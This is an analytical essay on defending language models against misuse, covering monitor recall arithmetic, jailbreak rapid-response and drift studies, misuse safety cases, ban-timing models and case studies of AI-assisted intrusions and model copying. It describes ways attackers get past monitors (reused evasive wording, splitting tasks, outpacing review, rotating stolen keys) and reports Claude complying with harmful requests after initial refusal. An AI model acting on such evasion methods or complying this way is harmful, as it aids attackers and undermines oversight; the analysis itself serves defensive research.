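Suppose the experts can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and that this catches any given harmful query from a competent attacker with probability r. If the attacker needs n harmful queries and the chance of catching each one is independent of the rest, the chance of catching him at least once is

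P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Greenblatt and Shlegeris use r = 5% and n = 100, which gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The company almost certainly finds the man even though the monitors miss 19 out of 20 harmful queries. The chance falls quickly with fewer queries, and the right-hand column shows how good the monitors would have to be to compensate.

| Harmful queries needed | Chance of catching the user at 5% recall | Recall needed for a 99.4% chance |
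|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

Sixteen tries give an attacker about even odds of getting past a filter that lets through 4.4% of attacks, but repeated tries also make the attacker easier to detect. A monitor with only 5% recall would have a 56% chance of detecting the attacker at least once over those sixteen tries.

### Where the calculation could fail

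Much depends on n, the number of queries an attacker needs. Redwood Research concedes in a footnote that between one and 30 could be enough if a model occasionally gives very good answers, such as a strong overall idea or a pointer to exactly the right source. Redwood doubts that this would help a bioterrorist much, but recognises that its argument might depend on the point. It would tolerate far more harmful queries for cybercrime, because there the damage grows with volume. Models also do more per request now than when Redwood wrote. One customer of an illicit reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, with experimental design, dosing and contingency plans, in about an hour. Anthropic did not block it, because the project focused on weakening a virus. A grant application is also far from being a weapon, but if one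 request now yields what used to take a long conversation, a monitor has fewer exchanges in which to catch the same amount of help.

The assumption of independence is at least as fragile. An attacker who finds wording that fools the monitors will use it again. Suppose one attacker in five has a method that always evades them, while the monitors catch 5% of everyone else's harmful queries. The chance of catching an attacker who needs 100 queries is then 0.8 × 99.4%, or about 80%, and it is no higher if he needs a thousand. The company might not notice the problem from its own tests. If it measured recall across all attackers, it would find an average of 4%, put that into the formula and expect to catch 98% of attackers who need 100 queries.

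Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that the plan would fail if a user could jailbreak the main model and consistently get past the monitors. The varied monitors are meant to make such a method hard to find, and the threat of a ban is meant to stop attackers from practising on the real system. They also propose a test that would address correlation directly. Teams of biologists and AI experts, who know the general design and can practise on a mock-up built from open models, would try to get through about 50 varied bioterrorism queries. The company would go ahead only if the teams were very likely to be caught. Such a test is much more informative than average recall, because the testers can look for one trick and keep using it. However, a real attacker may think of something the testers did not.

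Reviewers' mistakes and delays have a smaller effect on the chance of catching the user. If the human experts recognise only half of the harmful queries the monitors send them, effective recall falls to 2.5% and the chance of catching him to 92%. If he can send another 30 queries while his first flagged one waits for review, only the first 70 count, and the chance is 97%. A user who sends all 100 in an afternoon may finish before anyone reviews them. The paper therefore suggests pausing any account with many queries awaiting review.

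For this approach to work, catching the user must also stop the project. The 99.4% is the chance of detecting the user at least once. At 5% recall, the first detection takes an average of 20 harmful queries. A user who can then open another account can continue where he left off, so the plan relies heavily on passports and prosecution. Anthropic's cases show how hard this would be to enforce. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days of his ban, and many of his customers worked at institutions in countries where an FBI referral would have little effect. The platform also used a service with zero data retention, which leaves no stored conversations to review later.

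Greenblatt and Shlegeris raise a further objection themselves. If the company catches 99.4% of attackers and there are 200 of them, it should expect about one to succeed, and the chance that at least one does is roughly 70%. They reply that the company need not wait for all 200. It could adopt a rule that if more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapon construction are open at once, it must either shut down the biology model or make the monitoring substantially more reliable, for example by paying for more human review.

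The reply works well if attackers come one after another. The rule takes effect at the fourth open investigation, and the chance of catching each of the first four attackers is 98%. It works less well if many start in the same week, since some could finish before the company has confirmed four cases. Correlation is a problem here too. If one attacker in five has a method that the monitors never flag, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the first four gets through without being investigated.

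## The case for planning on safeguards being broken

Filters and monitors can both fail against someone who finds the right wording and keeps using it. People who defend computer networks have faced a similar problem for decades, since no firewall keeps every intruder out. Many of them now design networks as if someone has already broken in. They still try to keep attackers out, but they also plan how to detect intruders, limit what they can reach and remove them quickly.

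### How network defenders came to assume a breach

In *A Personal Message from the Author*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes changing his mind while writing a book on computer security. He had thought of security as foreseeing threats and preventing them with tools such as encryption. Two-thirds of the way through, he realised he had no hope to offer his readers, and he put the manuscript away for over a year. He could finish it only after deciding, in April 1999, that detection and response mattered as much as prevention.

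Prevention had a poor record in computer security. *The Process of Security* (Schneier, 2000) gives the example of the buffer overflow, a programming error that lets an attacker write data beyond the space a program has set aside for it. Experts had known about it since the 1960s, yet it was behind over two-thirds of the security advisories issued in 1998 by CERT, a body that warns of software flaws. Meanwhile, American credit card companies were losing $10 billion a year to fraud but stayed in business because they could estimate their losses and keep them manageable. As Schneier points out in *Network Security. Its Not About the Technology*, no bank goes without an alarm just because it has a good safe. He had a commercial interest in saying so, because he had founded a company that monitored other firms' networks.

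Schneier also proposed a way to judge a response. His newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2000), describes a "window of exposure" that stays open until users have installed a patch for a flaw. A later issue (Schneier, 2001) compares the window to the area under a graph of danger over time. If ten people a day exploit a secret flaw for 100 days, that makes 1,000 uses. A public flaw that 1,000 people a day exploit for two days has 2,000 uses, and so twice the area, despite its much shorter window. Defenders can therefore reduce the harm by patching sooner or by slowing the flaw's spread.

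Microsoft was using the term "assume breach" by November 2014, when *Red Teaming* applied it to Microsoft's cloud services. In fuller guidance, Microsoft says it plans on the assumption that major security events will happen at some point, and it treats even its own internal applications, user identities and networks as already compromised.

Assuming that safeguards will be broken changes how engineers build a system. Staff who run Microsoft's services get credentials that cover only the task at hand and expire automatically, which limits what a thief can do with them and for how long (Microsoft, 2019). Using several layers of protection gives the others a chance to compensate if one fails. Logs matter for the same reason, but somebody has to read them. Schneier describes an attacker who gets past both a firewall and an intrusion detector, but whose attempts to take control of a server appear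 in that server's logs.

Microsoft also rehearses with a full-time "red team" that attacks the company's live systems, but not customers' data, without warning the engineers who run them. A "blue team" has to notice the attack, work out how far it got, and remove the intruder. The blue team doesn't know whether an attack is real, so it treats every one as real. According to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, the blue team's goal is to reduce the average time to detection and recovery.

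American government guidance now gives similar weight to preventing break-ins and dealing with those that happen. *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (Pascoe, Quinn and Scarfone, 2024), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The last three would have no purpose if protection never failed.

### What a breach means for a language model

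For a provider, a successful jailbreak is the closest equivalent to a network break-in. But a network intruder often has to move between machines before reaching anything valuable, so defenders can remove him on the way, while a jailbreak may produce something valuable in the first answer. Assuming breach therefore helps most when an attacker needs many answers, or when many people are likely to use the same jailbreak.

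For a language model, the equivalent of limiting what an intruder can reach is limiting what one jailbreak can unlock. Redwood Research's plan to keep dangerous biology out of the main model would do this. When a provider learns of a jailbreak, it can search its logs for everyone else who used it and see what they got. With zero data retention, it could only watch for future uses.

A drill could work much as it does at Microsoft. An employee would open an ordinary account and use a new jailbreak without warning the reviewers, and the company would time how long it took to notice the jailbreak, ban the account and block the method. Suppose noticing it took six hours, banning the account took two more, and training and testing a new classifier took five days. Faster training would then shorten the time the jailbreak kept working much more than hiring more reviewers would. An ordinary jailbreak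 test would not measure these delays, because it ends when the model gives a harmful answer.

### Repairing defences after one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) apply this thinking to jailbreak research. They note that attackers have publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. They propose watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking each kind, rather than looking for a defence that nobody can break.

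They assume that a provider can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, but not before, perhaps because the check is slow or needs a person. In the experiment, a language model judges which attacks succeed. The results therefore show how well a provider can repair its defences after finding a jailbreak, not how likely it is to find one.

The researchers attacked three models, all guarded by the same input classifier, with six kinds of jailbreak. One kind put the request in a cipher, and another led the conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. The researchers gave the defenders one successful example of each kind. They then used jailbreak proliferation, retraining the classifier on harmless prompts and up to 1,000 machine-written imitations of each kind. They tested the result with new attacks of the same kinds and with variants the defenders had not seen, such as Morse code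 in place of a simpler code.

After one example of each kind of attack, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for unseen variants. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% after retraining on the original examples alone and about 1.3% after retraining on the imitations as well. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote rules for matching suspicious text, also worked well against similar attacks but much less well against the variants.

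However, the researchers had chosen the variants in advance. A real attacker would notice that his method had stopped working and look for a way around the repair. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the repair worked might exploit it, and that rapid response alone may not be enough if a single answer can do serious harm. Defenders may get some warning if people first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear.

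### Retraining every week

The jailbreaks people use change over time, so a classifier that works now may not work next year. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where users voted on which ones worked, and the researchers used the votes to estimate each jailbreak's popularity on a given day. A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

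Paying people to label all the new prompts every week would be expensive, so the researchers had the classifier label each week's prompts and retrained it on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version found 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, as many as a version retrained weekly on correct labels. A version they never retrained found 95.8%.

The method depends on new jailbreaks looking much like old ones. If the classifier labels an entirely new kind of jailbreak as harmless, retraining on that label reinforces the mistake. The data probably made the task easier than it would be for a provider, because about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts combined only 76 distinct jailbreaks with different harmful questions. The classifier would therefore often have seen the same wording in earlier weeks. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either don't know about the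 detector or don't try to get around it.

They built a separate tool, the active monitor, to detect unfamiliar jailbreaks. It tests prompts that produced an apparently harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, and the monitor attaches the jailbreak to ten other forbidden questions, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

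At a false positive rate of 1%, the active monitor found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It found only 81.5% of all attempts, because it skips prompts whose answers look harmless. It was less accurate overall than the classifier retrained each week, which found 99.8% of jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, but it did much better on jailbreaks unlike those in the data. For two kinds of automatically generated jailbreaks, the monitor found 79% and 51% of the successful prompts, while the retrained classifier found 14% and 10%.

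These results partly support Peng and colleagues' assumption that a provider can find jailbroken answers afterwards. A monitor that missed half the uses of a new jailbreak could still supply the one example a repair needs, if it found one early enough. Because the monitor raises false alarms, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could then add real examples to the classifier's training data.

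### From repair time to an estimate of risk

A provider that can repair its defences quickly still has to decide whether its model is safe enough to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical company might make that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example covers misuse by novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who would need more than two weeks to attempt large-scale harm.

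The company first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Skilled testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the company scores each answer by how helpful it is compared with an unguarded model's answer. For each tester, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting around the safeguards, which gives an evasion-cost curve. To make the testers try hard, the company pays them for success and ensures they own none of its shares.

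Constantly banning the testers would waste their time and make the results erratic, so the company tests bans separately. When a tester does something that would have got him banned, the company tells him so and adds a penalty to his time. The company bases the penalty on how long a second team takes to get a new account past its identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team cannot use. If a new account takes three days to obtain, a tester who would have lost four accounts gets a twelve-day penalty.

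The test also has to account for patching. In the example, the company retrains its defences every 24 hours, and a novice can use at most three answers a day. A jailbreak that lasts a day therefore gives him three useful answers, but a tester could use it to get the whole set. To prevent this, the company retrains during the test after every three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

The company now knows how long it takes to get around the safeguards, but not whether the delay would stop anyone. The authors connect the two with an equation:

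p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests and Q is the number a novice would make per day with an unguarded model, so r/Q is the number of days he would need to make them without safeguards. E(r) is the extra time he needs to get around the safeguards. p_pre and p_post give his chance of success after a given time without and with safeguards, respectively. The equation assumes that safeguards delay him but don't otherwise change what he does.

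Suppose a novice can make five requests a day to a model without safeguards, and getting around safeguards adds 0.4 days to each request. Without safeguards, he could make 150 requests in 30 days and have a 1% chance of success. With safeguards, he would need 90 days to make the same requests and have the same chance. If he gives up after 30 days, he will have made only 50 requests, which would have taken 10 days without safeguards.

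The annual risk also depends on how many people try and how long they persist:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The company calculates R once with p_post and once with p_none, the chance of success without any AI model. The difference is the "uplift", or the risk the model adds. At least one copy of the paper has p_pre in the formula for risk without AI, but it should be p_none according to the definitions.

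The table continues the invented example, with ten attempts a year. Eight people give up after 30 days and two after 90.

| | No model | Unguarded model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 30 days | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success after 90 days | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.028 |

The model adds 0.126 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.014 with them. The safeguards therefore remove about eight-ninths of the uplift, mostly by making people run out of patience.

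These figures hold only until someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate this, with novices starting their attempts at random times. The risk rises gradually because people need time to use the jailbreak, and with the paper's example settings it takes three months to pass the company's threshold. The company's policy is to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and recommend drills before release so that the company can be confident of meeting it.

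The total risk takes three months to reach the threshold, but some individuals would benefit from a jailbreak sooner. In the invented example, a novice who has worked against the safeguards for 30 days has made 10 days' worth of progress. If a jailbreak then removes the safeguards, he needs only 20 more days to reach a 1% chance of success, instead of 60. A company that took the full month to respond would be too late to stop him. The total risk stays low at first because few people are in his position. With ten attempts a year of these lengths, only about one is under way on an average day.

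### Guesswork, private jailbreaks and withdrawal

Nobody has good data on how many novices attempt large-scale harm or when they give up. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. In the invented example, if five of the ten people were willing to spend 90 days instead of two, the uplift from the model with safeguards would nearly double, from 0.014 to 0.0275. Ten times as many attempts would make the uplift ten times as high. The three-month figure depends on similar guesses. A company could choose pessimistic values throughout, but they worry that this would cause false alarms and burden the company needlessly. The calculation is more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards, because errors in the number of attempts or the damage from each success affect both equally.

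Attackers who keep their jailbreaks to themselves are harder to plan for. The one-month deadline starts when the company learns of a problem, through its testers, its monitoring, or a jailbreak that appears online or for sale. Someone who finds a method and tells nobody may use it for much longer. In the safety case, the company pays people for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice. A novice is then less likely to have a method the company lacks. This does little about a well-funded group that finds its own jailbreaks and doesn't want to sell them, and the example excludes such groups by assuming that only novices matter. Still, a private jailbreak has fewer users than a public one, and the company's monitoring may detect it.

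Repairs may also take too long, since Anthropic estimates that a fundamental flaw could take weeks or months to fix. If a repair took longer than the month, the company in the safety case would have to restrict access to its model. Honest customers would lose a service they pay for and might switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Managers would have to accept this based on an estimate they know is uncertain, and the evidence that they would do so is the company's own policy. A plan to withdraw only the dangerous capability, or to limit it to verified customers, would disrupt less of the service and so be more credible.

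A company could also use the prospect of quick repairs to justify weaker defences. Schneier, in *The Future of Incident Response*, complains that companies under-invest in protection and detection and rely on response to make up the difference. In the safety case, weaker safeguards would reduce E(r), raising the estimated risk even if the company repaired its defences just as quickly. A one-month deadline would not help against harms that a user could cause within days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open question.

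## Which harms must be blocked and which can be caught in time

Advocates of prevention and detection often disagree because they have different harms in mind. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, novices work for weeks, whereas a software agent can break into a company overnight.

A provider can rely more on detection when a user needs many answers to cause harm and the harm takes longer to follow. It can accept fewer failures when the damage is larger or harder to undo. For example, it can accept fewer failures that could lead to an epidemic, which nobody can reverse, than failures that could lead to a stolen payment, which a bank can sometimes refund.

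Harms also differ in when the damage occurs. A scam network robs one victim after another, so even a late ban protects some people. A weapon does no damage until it works, so stopping a weapons project even the day before an attack prevents all of the harm, but stopping it afterward prevents none.

The table applies these tests to six kinds of misuse. The entries are rough, and the last column gives the main defence needed against each kind.

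| Harm | Answers needed | Time to impact | Size and reversibility | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | One | None | Severe for each child; nobody can recall the copies | Blocking |
| Biological weapons advice | Dozens to thousands for a novice, though possibly fewer | Weeks to years | Possibly mass deaths; irreversible | Blocking, with detection as a second chance |
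| Agent-run intrusion | Hundreds to thousands of calls | Hours to days | Large thefts; victims can change passwords but not recover secrets | Blocking or automatic suspension |
| Phishing and scams | One per message, thousands for a large operation | Minutes to weeks for each victim | Limited per victim but large in total; money sometimes recoverable | Detection |
| Influence operations | Hundreds to thousands | Weeks to months, or until an election | Usually small; hard to reverse after a vote | Detection |
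| Copying a model's abilities | Hundreds of thousands to over 100 million | Weeks to months | Commercial loss and a rival model without the safeguards; irreversible | Detection, plus limits on what each answer reveals |

Defenders have to block sexual images of children before a model generates them, because the image is itself the harm. Finding the user afterwards can at most prevent further images.

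Copying is at the other extreme. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three AI laboratories. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly three million a day. Traffic on that scale gives a provider plenty to detect, but a ban halfway through may come too late, because Anthropic's research found that copying can add substantial ability with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The company also tries to make each answer less useful for training, for instance by having Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full.

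Influence operations usually leave more time to catch them. One French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable response. An election can shorten that time. A former editor at Russian state media used Claude while spreading false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary vote of September 2025. A ban after the vote could not have changed what people had already read.

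These categories are broad, and a single request can be much more urgent to stop than the operation it belongs to. For example, the operator behind the Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. One such text could get somebody arrested, and Claude refused to write it. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude at first refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. A provider that relied only on investigators to catch influence and surveillance work would act too late on requests like these.

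### A simple timing model

Suppose a user needs n harmful answers and gets v of them a day, so that he finishes in n/v days. A monitor flags each harmful answer with probability r, and the provider takes R days from the first flag to the ban. If the flags are independent, the average number of answers he could get before the ban is

1/r + vR

The first term is the wait for a flag, and the second is what he gets while the provider responds.

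A user who needs 100 harmful answers and gets 10 a day would finish in ten days. If the monitor catches 5% of harmful answers, it first flags him on average at the twentieth answer, on day 2. If the provider then takes three days to cut him off, he gets another 30 answers and is stopped on day 5 with 50 of the 100 he needs.

An agent, a model that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision, can work much faster. If it needs 2,000 calls to the model and makes 1,000 an hour, it finishes in two hours. The same monitor raises its first flag after 20 calls, or 72 seconds, but the three-day response comes 70 hours after the agent has finished. A perfect detector would flag the first call, 68 seconds earlier. To stop the agent halfway, the provider would have to act within 59 minutes of the monitor's first flag.

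No detector can help if R is longer than n/v, because the user finishes before the provider can act on even the earliest flag. Below that limit, the user can still greatly improve his chance of finishing by working faster, without finding a new jailbreak or fooling the monitor. If he asks 10 questions a day, he has a 97% chance of losing his account before he finishes. If he asks 30 a day, the chance falls to 40%, because only a flag among his first ten answers would come early enough.

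Banning a user helps only until they have the last answer they need, but other responses can work after that. A novice with full instructions for a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so the police may be able to stop him weeks after a ban would have become useless. In an intrusion run by an agent, the damage can begin while the agent is still making calls. For example, it may open a victim's database on its 900th call and spend the next 1,100 copying the contents.

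A scam may not depend on one final answer from the model. The dating-app studio's fake singles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. Taking three days to respond would have let through about half a million more, and each extra day would have done about as much harm as the one before. The provider can reduce the damage whenever it acts, but acting sooner reduces it more.

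### Query budgets for biology and cybercrime

Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research use a similar distinction to estimate how much misuse a provider can tolerate. Hundreds of queries might be enough to cause a catastrophe through a biological attack, so letting through even that many could be unacceptable. They see cybercrime differently because thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, and unless models become massively superhuman, they would mainly make this labour cheaper. If the goal is to keep damage below $100 million, they suggest, it might be enough to let no more than 100,000 cybercrime queries through.

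This budget assumes average damage of about $1,000 per query and lets the provider use a cheaper monitoring system. For cybercrime, Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that people might review the most suspicious 0.01% of inputs, a tenth of the share in their biology calculation. Their other precautions for biology are harder to apply here. A company probably cannot sell a model that is good at programming but contains no information useful to a hacker, and it may be unable to require a passport from every customer. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore propose estimating the total number of cybercrime queries and the resulting damage, and introducing identity checks if the damage reaches some threshold.

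AI agents have made it harder to justify relying on detection and response for cyber misuse. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes an operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Files recovered from his servers showed that AI carried out 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 prompts. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and detailed tax records, and that the attackers used both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

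If each command counts as one query, a budget of 100,000 queries would allow almost 19 breaches of this size. To keep total damage within $100 million, each breach could do no more than about $5.3 million of damage, or less than three cents for each stolen identity. Counting only the prompts would allow 92 breaches at about $1.1 million each. One very successful attack doesn't disprove an average, because many attacks fail and do no damage. But the average could rise quickly as agents get better at completing attacks.

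An attacker could also use up the budget very quickly. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, Claude performed several operations per second. At only two requests per second, one group would make 100,000 requests in about 14 hours. A provider that adds up suspicious queries at the end of each month would discover the overrun far too late to respond.

### How fast real intrusions have been

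Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) allows a rough comparison of attack and response speeds. The company detected the campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

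In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, copying and sorting a database took two to six hours, with five to twenty minutes of human review. Together, these two stages would take three to ten hours, while the investigation took ten days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because some bans came before the tenth day, but even a one-day response would have been too slow to interrupt an intrusion already under way.

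Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, which slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results. A more reliable model would have left defenders less time. Outsiders cannot verify much of this account. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed it because Anthropic published no technical indicators.

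The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report were at least as fast. People linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. In another case, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A different attacker targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, using one successful method with small changes for each.

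Stopping the model's help didn't always end an intrusion. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside victims' systems so that their access would survive a password change. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations altered one victim's backups so that restoring them would also restore the infection. In the 2025 case, Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had passed their access to other teams. Victims could still limit the damage if somebody warned them quickly, so notifying them is as urgent as banning the attackers.

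Other parts of the same operations went on for weeks. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen API key, the code that lets software use a customer's account, for about three weeks to attack more organisations. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. His software switched between keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. An identity check would not have stopped the affiliates or the activist, because the accounts belonged to real customers. Anthropic's response time would be counted only from the first sign of abuse, so the three weeks doesn't measure it.

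Detection is more useful against a whole campaign than against a single break-in, so it can do more than the agent example suggests. The Mexican operator ran 34 sessions in about seven weeks, or about one every day and a half, averaging 156 commands each. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of catching each command, it would almost certainly have flagged him in the first session. If the provider had then taken three days to respond, he would have completed about two more sessions. Assuming that he worked at an even pace and could not come back, the provider would have stopped about nine-tenths of the campaign.

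Schneier reports in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Claude warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic investigated claims by the security firm Gambit, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. A three-day response would have done little for the agencies the user attacked first, but it could have helped those attacked later a great deal.

The biological cases generally moved more slowly. One researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's biological classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, so he used two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that he got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Blocking limited what he could learn in the weeks before he was banned.

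### Stopping an agent within minutes

If people respond too slowly to stop an agent, the provider can let software pause the account. But honest users' agents also make many calls. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of an attacker's calls and 0.1% of an honest user's. An honest programmer whose agent makes 1,000 calls an hour would be flagged about once an hour, so the provider cannot pause every account at its first flag.

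It could instead pause an account that gets at least five flags in 200 calls, which take this agent 12 minutes. An attacker would average ten flags in that time and would have about a 97% chance of reaching five. For the honest agent, the chance is about two in a million. The attacker who needed 2,000 calls would then lose access after making a tenth of them. High speed lets an agent finish before a person can respond, but it also gives the software a lot of evidence quickly.

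Here too, flags often won't be independent. A professional who tests clients' networks for weaknesses does much the same things as an intruder and could set off the monitor all day, while an intruder may avoid setting it off at all. The spies in the 2025 case claimed to work for real security firms and divided their attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. A filter that checked one task at a time would probably have let each one through, and a reviewer who put the tasks together might do so only after the theft. Fast, disguised intrusions are therefore hard to block and hard to catch in time, which is a strong reason to check customers' identities before giving them the most capable hacking tools.

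Blocking has a similar problem in biology. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or to poisons. The classifier mostly allowed this work, as Anthropic intended, because it was built to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot allow the beneficial work and block the harmful work when the user's intent is unclear. The company wants to reserve such abilities for trusted users and keep enough data to identify misuse.

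### How much misuse each approach covers

Nobody has published a count of all misuse, but high-volume abuse would probably make up most of the total. The copying campaigns from March to July 2026 that Anthropic attributes to five Chinese companies involved about 190 million exchanges. The dating apps accounted for 2.4 million, and the bird flu researcher for a few thousand. Nearly all of these exchanges were part of misuse that went on long enough for detection to have a chance of catching it.

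Counting messages exaggerates the case for detection, because one copying campaign outweighs thousands of frauds in the count. Published investigations also leave out much of what filters prevent, since a user who gives up after a filter blocks his first request may leave no operation to investigate. Anthropic's September report does not cover sexual images of children.

Blocking can also move misuse without ending it. Staff at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when its safeguards degraded their results. They then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival laboratory's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards worked, but counting this as a prevented case of misuse would overstate what they achieved.

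Ranking harms by expected cost can give very different results from ranking them by number of cases. Suppose, for illustration, that scams using a model cost victims $1 billion a year, and that the model also creates a one-in-1,000 annual chance of an epidemic costing $1 trillion. The expected annual cost of the epidemic is also $1 billion, equal to that of the scams. If the chance is one in 100, the epidemic accounts for 91% of the expected harm; if it is one in 10,000, it accounts for 9%. Even at one in 100, there is a 97% chance of no epidemic in three years, so three years without one would be unsurprising under any of these assumptions.

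Much of the disagreement is about that probability. A fraud investigator may see many cases in which a late ban still protected people, while someone who works on biological weapons may never see a successful attack but has to plan for one in which a late ban protects nobody. Each can be right about their own field and still recommend the wrong priorities for the whole company. The table's six rows suggest that detection covers most misuse by count, while blocking covers the rare cases that could make up most of the expected harm. Intrusions don't fit this division neatly, because they are already fairly common and can do serious damage within hours.

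Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty by giving novices an unguarded model and safe stand-ins for the difficult steps of a weapons project, then recording how many answers they needed and over how many days. If most succeeded with five good answers, a monitor with 5% recall would rarely catch them in time, and the defense would have to rely almost entirely on blocking. If they needed several hundred answers over months, a slow investigation would be much more useful.

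For intrusions and scams, providers already hold much of the evidence. For each case, they could publish the dates of the first harmful answer, the first flag, the ban and the first known damage. Outsiders could then work out how often the ban came before any known damage, and how much damage a faster response would have prevented. The cases would have to be a random sample of enforcement actions, because notable investigations tend to be unusual in their timing and in how much damage was preventable. Providers would also need to search for abuse they had missed, or the sample would include only attackers slow or careless enough to get caught.

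## What spam, payment fraud and platform abuse have taught

Advocates of detection and response often appeal to the experience of email services, banks and social networks, which have dealt with abuse for much longer than the few years language model providers have had. None of these businesses has ended abuse, but they have kept it low enough that most customers stay. Whether the same methods suit language models depends on why they worked for these businesses.

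### What a spam message earns

Email services block much spam based on who sent it. A receiving server can refuse messages from machines whose network addresses are on a blacklist because they have sent spam before. Content filters then scan the remaining messages and move suspicious ones to a spam folder. Spammers responded to blacklists by sending through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and to content filters by varying each message and sending more.

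*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured what spammers still earned. The researchers infected some of their own machines so that these would join the Storm botnet and relay its orders. They then changed the orders so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Over 26 days, one campaign for an online pharmacy sent 347.6 million messages this way. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 reached the purchase page. The researchers counted those 28 as sales, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent, although their copy of the site took no payments.

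The filters worked well at large email services. Gmail let about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages into the researchers' test inboxes, and Hotmail let in none. Hijacked computers were also blacklisted quickly. Of those that reported back, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive orders. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. But many small email domains seemed to have no effective defence, and spammers could reach plenty of people through them collectively.

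A spammer makes money as long as

c × m > k

where c is the chance that a message leads to a sale, m is his share of the price and k is the cost of sending one message. Filters reduce c and blacklists raise k, so together they can make a campaign unprofitable while still missing some of its messages.

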